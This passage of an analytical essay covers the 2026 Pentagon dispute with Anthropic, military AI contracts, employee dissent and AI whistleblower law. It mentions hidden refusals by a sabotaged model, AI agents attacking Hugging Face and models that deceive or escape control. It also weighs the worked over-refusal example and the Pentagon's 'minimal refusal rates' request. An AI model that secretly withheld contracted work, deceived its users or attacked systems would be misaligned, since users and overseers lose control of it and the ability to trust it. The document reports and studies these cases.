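On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. According to an Anthropic executive whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. These threats seem inconsistent, because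 the first implies that the company is a likely saboteur and the second that it is essential to national security.

Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, even business unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Michael was still negotiating with Amodei on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal designation, when he emailed him a draft with the comment "I think we are very close here."

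Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its revenue from defence-related clients by 50 to 100% and its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers wrote to ask what the designation meant for them.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued on 9 March. Thirty-eight people who worked at major AI companies filed a brief supporting it, arguing that the punishment would discourage professional debate about the risks of AI. Some of them, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, worked for competitors that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

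Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for criticising it in public, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and applied the law on supply chain risks to a company that didn't fit the definition. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

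The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the company has had less success challenging that designation. In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military supply during a war. At a hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026), but on 25 September the court upheld it two to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design"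 so that Claude would not perform tasks the contract allowed.

That reasoning should interest anyone who does alignment training, because a customer who distrusts the developer can see such training as sabotage. Lin had considered this fear and found little basis for it. Anthropic can't alter a model once the Pentagon has it, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it. Tests for hidden refusals, like the benchmarks for suppressed information that Ball and Hackemann want, would address the fear better than assurances from either side.

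Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, wrote on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed three major panel rulings for the executive since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and bar its use in defence work.

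### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's main argument was that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the armed forces fight. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. As a practical example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had offered to make exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called to ask in real time. No commander would want to depend on a company answering the phone. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

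Some critics of military AI share part of this worry. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that private companies should not make decisions in warfare that are the duty of states (*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, 2026). Pepper's similar warning about an oligarchy of lawyers applies more strongly to a company whose model the armed forces already depend on than to one engineer who declines a job.

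Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which would have left the government free to do as it liked without Claude. The government's answer to that offer is the weakest part of its case. A state that can take its business elsewhere loses little when a company refuses, and allowing it to ruin the company as well makes refusal nearly impossible for any firm smaller than Anthropic.

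Hardly anyone in this dispute opposed defence work as such. OpenAI argued that the American military needs strong AI because its potential adversaries are adopting it, and that the people defending the country should have the best tools. Hassabis defended Google's change of policy by saying the world had become more dangerous and nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not a private company, makes military decisions. Turner told Google's leaders that he did not object to working with a lawful administration of either party.

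They disagreed about whether "lawful" is a sufficient limit. It would be nearly sufficient if the law met Pettit's conditions and covered what AI can do. But legislators wrote much of surveillance law when assembling a file on one person took a roomful of analysts. Anthropic's limit also protected only Americans. Google employees kept a petition to the same narrow demand to improve its chances, though many signers wanted to protect people everywhere from warrantless surveillance. Turner later regretted the compromise. Foreigners are also non-clients, and they can't vote for better US laws.

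### What OpenAI and Google signed

Before agreeing to any deal, OpenAI spent months considering whether its employees would accept "all lawful uses" on an unclassified military platform, according to Albergotti's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (2026). It then agreed to a classified deal on 27 February. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reported that chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that he wanted to do the right thing and not "the easy thing that looks strong but is disingenuous". Google signed a deal in late April.

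OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clauses of its contract, including language on surveillance added on 2 March. Google's wording comes from press reports that Turner quotes.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's contract | Google's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Most military uses | "All lawful purposes" | "Any lawful government purpose" |
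| Autonomous weapons | Prohibited | Model will not "independently direct" them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Model "should not be used for" them without appropriate human oversight and control |
| Domestic surveillance | Mass surveillance of Americans prohibited | Model "shall not be intentionally used" for surveillance of Americans, consistent with applicable law | Model "should not be used for" mass surveillance |
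| Safety filters | A monitor that can't intervene and whose results Anthropic can't see | OpenAI keeps full discretion | Google helps to adjust them at the government's request |
| Main objection | Anthropic can't see or stop a violation | The weapons clause follows existing rules, which may permit too much | "Should not" doesn't bind anyone, and Google has no veto over lawful operations |

*Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that critics question whether the limits in OpenAI's contract hold under current law and policy. The weapons clause applies only where another rule already requires human control. If Pentagon policy lets a drone choose its own targets, the clause doesn't forbid it. OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so the Pentagon can't loosen the limits by rewriting its policy. This protects against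 future changes, but it doesn't close gaps that already exist in the rules.

OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model. The Pentagon reaches it only through the cloud, OpenAI runs its own filters, and its cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI has a good point about Anthropic, which had no technical means of enforcing its limits and couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude. OpenAI also says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the weapon itself, but a model in the cloud could still draw up a list of targets for a weapon to attack an hour later. It is unclear what OpenAI's researchers could do if they saw a lawful use that crossed one of the company's red lines. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but a lawful use might not break them.

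Google's limits are weaker still. The contract states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" the two disputed purposes without appropriate human oversight and control. On one reading, the oversight condition applies to both purposes, so mass surveillance would be acceptable with suitable supervision. Google told its staff that it was providing access to commercial models on industry-standard terms, which it considered a responsible way to support national security. Turner suspects that for classified work the models run on servers inside a military network, where Google sees nothing. He adds that reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers is one of the best ways to catch it deceiving its users, and that a closed military network won't by default have anyone trained to do this.

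### A model that rarely refuses

In September 2026 The Intercept published part of a Pentagon document it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. The document listed what OpenAI was to deliver, including the "testing, evaluation, and refinement" of special models for national security that would have "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI had agreed in writing on 6 February to an expanded contract with the same version number as the document.

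OpenAI says the document was an early draft, that it rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The Pentagon also says no active contract contains the phrase. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the files it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Neither side has released the full contract. So the Pentagon evidently asked for such a model, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI ever agreed to provide one.

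Khlaaf took the phrase to mean a model with few or no safeguards. The request matters to AI safety practitioners because their job is to test, evaluate and refine models, and they can use what they know about training a model to refuse requests to remove that behavior.

Reducing refusals can serve a legitimate purpose. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main American public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Few people would object, since an agency that fights epidemics has to be able to ask about pathogens.

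A refusal rate doesn't show whether a developer has made that kind of repair or the kind Khlaaf fears. Suppose a model refuses 40 of an intelligence office's 1,000 requests. In 38 of them, analysts want help with tasks like translating a captured bomb manual. In the other two, someone wants a list of Americans who went to a protest. After retraining, the model refuses only two requests. Its refusal rate is 0.2% whether those are the two protest requests or two of the other 38. If the contract demands a rate as close to zero as possible, the developer has to remove the justified refusals too.

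An engineer whose manager gives her this task could agree to reduce refusals for a written list of purposes and ask to report separately on requests that should still be refused. She would be refusing part of the task, and a customer with legitimate aims should readily accept that.

### Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner was an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and his essay is an unusually full account of an attempt to stop a military contract from inside the company. His effort began with Google's ties to law enforcement. In January 2026 federal officers killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the department responsible. On 9 February he wrote to Dean, who suggested emailing the heads of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Turner emailed them and says none replied.

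On 25 February, two days before Anthropic's deadline, Turner was at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI in Paris. He asked Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists alive, for a public statement supporting Anthropic and opposing unregulated autonomous weapons. Bengio's office declined. Turner then approached Stuart Russell, who chairs the association's steering committee and has campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade. Russell told the closing session that the association would probably poll its members on whether to defend Anthropic's right to refuse. Turner paid $75 to join so he could vote, but the poll never took place.

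Inside DeepMind he had more success. Within a day or two, about 250 colleagues signed a petition asking Dean to do everything in his power to stop any deal that crossed the same two lines. Turner also helped recruit signatories, including Dean, for the brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times reported in March that these signatures had made some Pentagon officials more reluctant to rely on Google, because the signatures reminded them of Maven.

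Turner thought a mass protest would fail and that Dean alone might succeed, because losing him would badly hurt Google. A company facing ten resignations can offer a few of the ten a large bonus, after which the others may back down. If ten people each have a 90% chance of standing firm, all ten will do so only about 35% of the time. This makes joint refusal difficult, but a group can plan for some losses, while Turner's plan depended entirely on one man.

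He wanted Dean to have something specific to propose, so he spent part of his holiday writing a 25-page counterproposal. It had two standards for government customers with coercive powers:

1. A human must have appropriate control over each use of force. Systems that shoot down incoming munitions are exempt.
2. The customer may not use AI to turn bulk data into files on people who aren't already specific subjects of an investigation, whatever their nationality.

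A seven-member review body would advise on contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business and a ten-day limit on delays. Managers could overrule it, but all the company's AI staff would be told in a yearly report that they had. If the government insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask to see the legal memos that made the intended uses lawful. If Congress passed substantial laws on these subjects, Google could retire the standards. This would partly answer Pepper's objection, since the company could drop the engineers' rules once elected representatives had made their own.

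Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea. On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Turner says they never did. In late April he and more than 600 other employees signed a letter asking Google to refuse all classified AI contracts. Google signed the Pentagon deal anyway, and Turner resigned without another job.

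Readers can't check his descriptions of private conversations, as he acknowledges. He doesn't quote private remarks without permission, and he gives few details of the lunch. The petition, the brief, the counterproposal and Russell's remarks to the conference are easier to check. Dean, Hassabis, Russell and Bengio don't seem to have replied publicly to the essay, and they may well remember these events differently.

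Turner judges Dean and Hassabis most harshly. In 2018, both signed the Future of Life Institute's pledge not to take part in or support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. He argues that they should publicly explain how staying at Google fits the pledge, withdraw from the pledge, or leave Google. That seems reasonable to ask of anyone who signs a public promise. He is less convincing when he infers from the contract's weak wording that Dean never threatened to resign. Dean could have made the threat without success, or concluded that Google would call his bluff.

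### Other departures from Google

Turner knew of one other person who left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android system, who said that management had "lost its moral compass". More resigned in October, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently through the grid. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that her unease began with Project Nimbus, a contract under which Google supplies AI tools to Israel's military. She stopped work the day after the Pentagon deal became public in April, using sick leave and holiday.

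Liguori's objection goes much further than Turner's or Anthropic's, because no contract wording would satisfy her. In a letter to colleagues, she wrote that she no longer expected the company's technology to benefit society, and that racing to deploy AI agents in the present world would be "a net evil". Her work had nothing to do with weapons, so her complicity was slight on Lepora and Goodin's account. But it is harder for anyone at a company to say which work is separate when the model is general-purpose, because an improvement that helps it plan a power grid may also help it plan an air strike.

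Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, left the same month. He had published the essay *Trust is not Governance*, which Turner cites to support his view that well-meaning people in senior positions can't replace binding rules.

### What each kind of refusal achieved

| Form of refusal | Case | Cost | Reach | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declining a task | Liguori stops work, April 2026 | Her leave | One person's work | None visible |
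| Petition | Google staff on Maven, 2018 | Low for most signers | One contract and company policy | Google let the contract lapse and kept a pledge for under seven years |
| Petition | Google staff on the Pentagon deal, 2026 | Low for most signers | One contract | Google signed |
| Court brief | 38 AI workers, March 2026 | Possible trouble with employers | Anthropic's case and officials' view of Google | Some officials became warier of Google |
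| Contract limits | Anthropic, 2026 | Possibly billions of dollars | All military use of Claude | Pentagon barred Claude |
| Resignation | Turner, Mayrhofer and Liguori, 2026 | A salary and any influence inside | One person's work, plus publicity | No known change to the contract |

The refusals that required the most sacrifice were not the most effective. Petitioning required the least, and it worked at Google in 2018 but failed there in 2026. Maven, the contract at issue in 2018, was small, and nobody in government threatened to destroy Google for dropping it. By April 2026, Google had seen the government try to cripple a competitor for refusing, and OpenAI had already signed an agreement.

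Contract limits are the broadest form of refusal because they apply to everything a customer does with a model. They are also the easiest for a customer to avoid, by finding another supplier. OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had all agreed in 2025 to build prototypes for the Pentagon. Even if each had a 70% chance of refusing to allow "all lawful uses", and each decided independently, the Pentagon would still find a willing supplier about two times in three. The companies could make this less likely by agreeing to refuse together, but competitors who do that risk an antitrust suit.

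Anthropic may still have changed what its competitors signed. Both OpenAI's and Google's contracts mention autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the two subjects on which Anthropic refused to compromise, and OpenAI added its stronger wording on surveillance within days of the ultimatum. But those clauses might have been there anyway. OpenAI says it already had the same red lines, and nobody can observe how negotiations would have gone if Anthropic had given in. The replaceability argument is hard to test for the same reason, since we don't know who took over Turner's research or whether they do it less carefully.

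The record also leaves out most refusals that succeed quietly, because an engineer who talks her manager out of a bid has no reason to write about it. Companies can refuse quietly too. On 11 February 2026, while Turner was waiting for an answer to his emails, Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, although its entry had been among the successful ones. Google told the Pentagon that it lacked "resourcing", but Bloomberg later saw records showing that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

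## Cases of dissent, and what the law protects

Google withdrew from the drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review. Many practitioners have no access to such a review, and whether anyone listens to their objections depends on the people they work with. The law matters mostly when those people fail to support them.

### Duties to colleagues

In the camera case, the engineer's colleague declines to work on the system, and their manager calls her difficult. The engineer doesn't share her objection and has no duty to refuse as well, but the colleague can expect the engineer to describe her reasons accurately. If she objected to the police list and the manager tells people she couldn't cope with the workload, the engineer can correct him in one sentence. The engineer may also take over her share of the work, but doing so doesn't show that she was wrong.

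The second engineer checked the error rate and got the same figures, but an honest review also required asking where the recordings came from. If a reviewer goes easy on a friend's report, the friend may learn about the fault from the police or a newspaper.

Getting credit is especially hard for testers, because companies celebrate launches and a good test may delay one. A tester whose finding held up a release for a month has probably done more for the public than whoever wrote the feature. A tester named on a report also shares responsibility for what it says, so a manager who cuts her caveats should let her take her name off it.

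A team can give an objection a fair hearing and still reject it, since reopening every decision would make it hard to finish any work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a formal procedure for employees who disagree with a decision on professional grounds. The employee explains the disagreement in writing, and a small panel reviews it. The employee can propose candidates for one of the panel's seats and can appeal the result to a more senior official. An AI company could copy this procedure fairly easily. Objectors who lost would still get a written answer, and people could later check the records to see whether the team had ever changed a release in response to an objection.

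Retaliation includes more than dismissal. Colleagues who cannot fire an objector can still leave her out of meetings or warn her next employer about her. One of the developers interviewed in 2022 feared that kind of blacklisting.

Colleagues also owe each other some confidentiality. If the objector tells the engineer that she is thinking of calling a regulator, the engineer should normally keep it private, because telling the manager would expose her before she had done anything. But confidentiality doesn't outweigh a serious danger to other people. If she had found a fault that could kill someone and wanted it hidden, the engineer would have to tell somebody who could fix it.

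### People who read the worst material

A developer training a filter to block descriptions of child abuse needs people to read and label examples. Time magazine reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya had done this for OpenAI through a contractor, for less than $2 an hour. Some of the text described sexual abuse, torture and suicide in detail. The filter protected ChatGPT's users, but the work of labeling examples for it harmed the workers' health.

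Red-teamers have a somewhat different problem, because they help produce the disturbing material. To find out whether a chatbot will help an abuser, a tester may have to spend hours writing as one. Sachin Pendse and colleagues argue in *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) that red-teamers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety issue, and they look for remedies in jobs with similar demands, including acting, therapy, war photography and content moderation. Actors, for example, have routines for stepping out of a role after a performance, whereas a red-teamer may go straight from writing as an abuser to other work.

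This is an argument by analogy, so it doesn't show how many red-teamers become ill or which precautions work best. Simple precautions still seem worth taking. A team can rotate the worst tasks, let people decline a topic without giving a reason, and pay for counselling that isn't reported to their manager. Automating attacks also helps, although someone still has to read the answers that get past the model's safeguards. These protections should extend to contractors, who often do the most unpleasant work and have the least power to object to it.

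### Two million dollars and a signature

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

An agreement like this also affects the public. If former employees lose a large sum of money for criticising a company, outsiders will hear mostly from those who are content, and may conclude that hardly anyone is worried. A company can reasonably expect people who leave to keep its trade secrets, but a lifelong ban on criticism goes much further, since it also covers opinions and publicly known facts.

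In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism about risk and to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to let staff raise concerns openly, as long as staff protected trade secrets, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. Ordinary whistleblower laws gave the signatories little protection because those laws mostly cover reports of lawbreaking, and much of what worried them was legal.

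### Two accounts of a dismissal

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan for an "adult mode" and raised concerns about child safety. Sayidali and colleagues report that this happened within weeks of her objections. OpenAI said that it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, and that her objections played no part. She denies the allegation.

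Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The timing looks suspicious, but people who work on controversial products often raise objections, so a dismissal for any reason could follow one. A company that wanted to retaliate, though, would look for a respectable reason. A complaint against the employee may even be genuine, and managers may still treat it more harshly because the employee had annoyed them.

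Lawyers deal with this uncertainty by deciding who has to prove what. Under California's SB 53, whose whistleblower section FindLaw reproduces, an employee first has to show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A company with a well-documented complaint against the employee could still win, and it should, because raising a concern shouldn't make someone impossible to fire.

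However, SB 53 might not have helped this executive. Its safety provisions cover mass-casualty events, so they would not cover an adult mode that harmed children one at a time.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a seven-post thread. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). He thought that OpenAI's staff hadn't grasped how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing because they trusted no competitor to be as careful.

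Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares there would vest, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*. That makes it harder to dismiss his warning as promotion for the company. He still holds shares in OpenAI, but he criticised OpenAI too. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but he feared that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners in the future.

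Two employees who were staying at Anthropic then publicly supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, confirmed that staff really believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team and was writing in a personal capacity, said that more senior employees were more concerned. He wrote that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

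Hubinger and Marks's support matters more than the number of people who read the thread. A resignation is easy to dismiss as one person's grievance, but they were staying in their jobs. They also gave Coxon the fair hearing that colleagues owe a dissenter, without having to agree that he should leave.

In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and notes that Amodei then published a plan to keep building. So Coxon had told the public what Anthropic's leaders already knew and believed.

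### Cantrill's criticism

The software engineer Bryan Cantrill thought Coxon had abused the public's trust. In an essay called *The contagion of fear*, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Cantrill recalls that as a young man he caused needless panic among people who knew less about technology than he did. Coxon had mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and "extinction-level bioweapons" without explaining how either would happen, and he is not an expert on these subjects. Most readers can't check such claims. Cantrill argues that they rely on experts, who should therefore be careful about what they claim, especially when they raise an alarm.

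Insiders who frighten people without good reason do harm. Some readers will worry about a danger they can do nothing about, and others will stop listening, so a better-founded warning later will do less good. Cantrill's demand for a biologist is also fair. Governments and companies employ people who test whether models can help with weapons, and a warning about bioweapons should cite their results.

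Silence can mislead people too. If the people building a technology privately put the chance of extinction above 10%, and the public hears only about new features, the public will wrongly assume that the builders are calm, and the builders will have let that belief stand. Doctors mention the possibility of cancer before they are certain of it, for example by telling a patient that a lump is probably harmless but needs a scan.

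Both arguments are partly right, because Coxon made two kinds of claim. He knew a lot about what his colleagues believed and how models behave in training, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed much of it. His claims about bioweapons were outside his expertise. The hacking claim was less speculative than Cantrill suggests, since AI agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, although such attacks fall far short of extinction. A careful warning would separate these claims, as a good test report separates what the testers measured from what they suspect.

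Hubinger's 10% also needs a caveat, because it is an informed guess rather than an experimental result. Nolan points out that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of AI. These figures show that the worry is common among experts, but not that it is correct.

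### De George's conditions

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test for whether an employee may or must blow the whistle. He developed it while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. In outline, there are five conditions:

1. The company's product or policy will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the danger to their immediate superior.
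3. The superior did nothing effective, and the employee has tried the other channels inside the company, including the board if necessary.
4. The employee has documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that the danger is serious and likely.
5. The employee has good reason to think that going public will bring about the necessary change, and that the chance of success is worth the personal risk.

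Whistleblowing is permissible if the first three conditions hold, and obligatory if all five do. The test doesn't mention the law, so a danger that breaks no rule can qualify. Uncertainty is more of a problem, because the first condition requires that the product *will* do harm, which hardly any AI safety practitioner could honestly claim about a future model. Read strictly, the condition would forbid nearly every early warning, so it makes more sense to ask whether the risk of harm is serious.

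Coxon's warning then seems permissible. The harm he feared was as serious as a harm can be. It isn't clear how far he pursued his concerns inside Anthropic, but the chief executive already agreed with most of them and would have learned little from another internal report. The warning was probably not obligatory, because Coxon had no documents showing that the danger was likely and no strong reason to expect the companies to stop.

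The engineer in the camera case has much better evidence. Anyone can check the calculation that 11 in 12 flags are wrong, and the police could act on it the same day. If the company refused to pass it on and every internal channel failed, the engineer might well have a duty under De George's test to tell the police directly, provided that wrongful stops count as serious harm and the personal risk is bearable.

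### How likely is likely enough?

The word "likely" in the fourth condition is too strict for some dangers. Suppose a tester suspects that a medical chatbot has a fault that would injure 1,000 people. She thinks there is a 10% chance that the fault is real, and a 30% chance that a public warning would get it fixed in time. On average, the warning prevents 0.1 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 30 injuries. But if she is wrong, the warning will scare people away from a chatbot that is good at spotting strokes, and 50 of them will come to harm. The expected harm is 0.9 × 50 = 45 injuries, so she shouldn't go public yet.

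She should certainly tell her manager, because an email does almost no harm if she is wrong. She should also look for more evidence. If she becomes more than about 14% sure, which is still far from "likely", she should warn the public, because the expected benefit of a warning then exceeds its expected harm.

Cantrill could reply that if every tester went public at a 14% chance that the fault was real, six in seven alarms would be false. People would learn to ignore them, and the 30% chance of getting a fault fixed would fall. So testers as a group have a reason to wait for more evidence than one tester acting alone would need.

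The arithmetic is a poor guide when the risk is extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, a warning that had a 1% chance of averting a one-in-a-million disaster would still save 80 lives on average, so almost any guess at the odds would justify almost any warning. De George's demand for evidence that would convince an impartial observer helps prevent this, but it shouldn't be an absolute requirement, because nobody will ever have a documented record of human extinction.

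### A duty that comes from one's own work

Michael Davis, the philosopher who explained engineers' duties by their agreement with one another, criticised tests like De George's in a 1996 article, *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*. One of his examples was Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had opposed the Challenger launch. Boisjoly is among the most admired whistleblowers in engineering, but he gave his evidence after the astronauts had died, too late to prevent that harm. Davis also thought it odd to base the duty to blow the whistle on preventing harm at little personal sacrifice, when whistleblowers usually suffer badly for speaking out.

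Davis proposed that the duty comes from complicity. Roughly, people have to speak up when they have good reason to believe that their organisation is doing something seriously wrong and that their own work will contribute to it if they stay silent. This fits safety testers unusually well. A tester whose clean result appears in a misleading brochure has helped mislead the buyer, even if every number she wrote was true. She doesn't need to predict how many people will come to harm before she has a duty to correct the brochure.

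It fits Coxon less well. His research helped build the models, but he ended that contribution by resigning, and people disagree about whether building them is a serious wrong.

### Four laws compared

Employees who are morally permitted to speak out can still lose their jobs for it. The United States has no single whistleblower law, and Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether existing rules would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. The table compares California's SB 53, the European Union's whistleblower directive as it applies to the AI Act, New York's general whistleblower law, and a bill before the US Congress.

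| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Danger to the public from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Court orders and legal fees, besides ordinary employment remedies |
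| EU directive with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, job applicants and former staff, plus relatives and colleagues at risk of retaliation | Actual or likely breaches of the AI Act | The employer or an authority; the public in some cases | Interim relief and full compensation under national law |
| New York's section 740 | Employees and individual contractors, current or former | Breaches of law; "substantial and specific" dangers to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body, usually the supervisor first | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, sometimes punitive damages |
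| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Breaches of federal law; failure to deal with a "substantial and specific" danger; security lapses that could allow theft of a model | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |

### California's threshold

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls the casualty threshold unprecedented and notes that New York's law covers a danger to even one person.

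This gives some strange results. A fault that is certain to kill 40 people, in a model that has escaped control, falls below the threshold. A different fault with a 1% chance of causing an incident that kills 1,000 has an expected toll of ten deaths, a quarter of the first, but it could qualify if a court considers a 1% risk "material". The chatbot that gives wrong doses for infants could kill hundreds without qualifying, because the deaths would happen one at a time.

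The law also doesn't protect most outsiders, including contractors and evaluation firms, which frontier companies often use for red-teaming. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who could qualify. Lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count as a catastrophic risk, so an employee worried about a lawful military use could not rely on the catastrophic-risk provision.

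The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A company must have revenue of more than $500 million a year to count as a large developer under SB 53, and at that rate it takes in $10,000 in about eleven minutes. A lawsuit by the employee is a more serious deterrent.

SB 53 is stronger on dishonesty. It forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, and it protects any employee who reports such a statement to the government with a reasonable belief that the company made it. Large developers also have to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with their directors every quarter, which makes it hard for a director to claim not to have known if the company does nothing.

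### Europe's reliance on breaches

The EU's whistleblower directive covers far more people, and since 2 August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. It has no general protection for reporting dangerous but lawful conduct. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so failing to deal with a serious danger may be a breach. The directive also covers reports of acts that defeat the purpose of the rules, and it protects reports based on reasonable suspicion.

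The engineer in the camera case would be better protected in Europe than in California. The AI Act bans the police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding suspects in certain serious crimes. Using it to find people listed only for organising a march would almost certainly fall outside those exceptions. The engineer could report this even though the police, not the company, would be breaking the law, because the directive also covers breaches by organisations that people deal with through their work. However, the AI Act doesn't apply to systems built exclusively for military or national security purposes.

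Europe is also the only one of the four that expressly protects some public disclosures. An employee may go to the press if an authority has failed to act in time, or if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public. Coxon's thread would probably not have qualified even there, since he didn't allege a breach.

### The bill in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. The bill would bar employers from punishing employees for reporting what they reasonably believe is a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Federal law has used the same standard for government employees for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts applying it have not required anything close to a catastrophe. In a letter quoted by the Senate Judiciary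 Committee, supporters argued that past whistleblowers had often revealed conduct that was "dangerous but not yet illegal".

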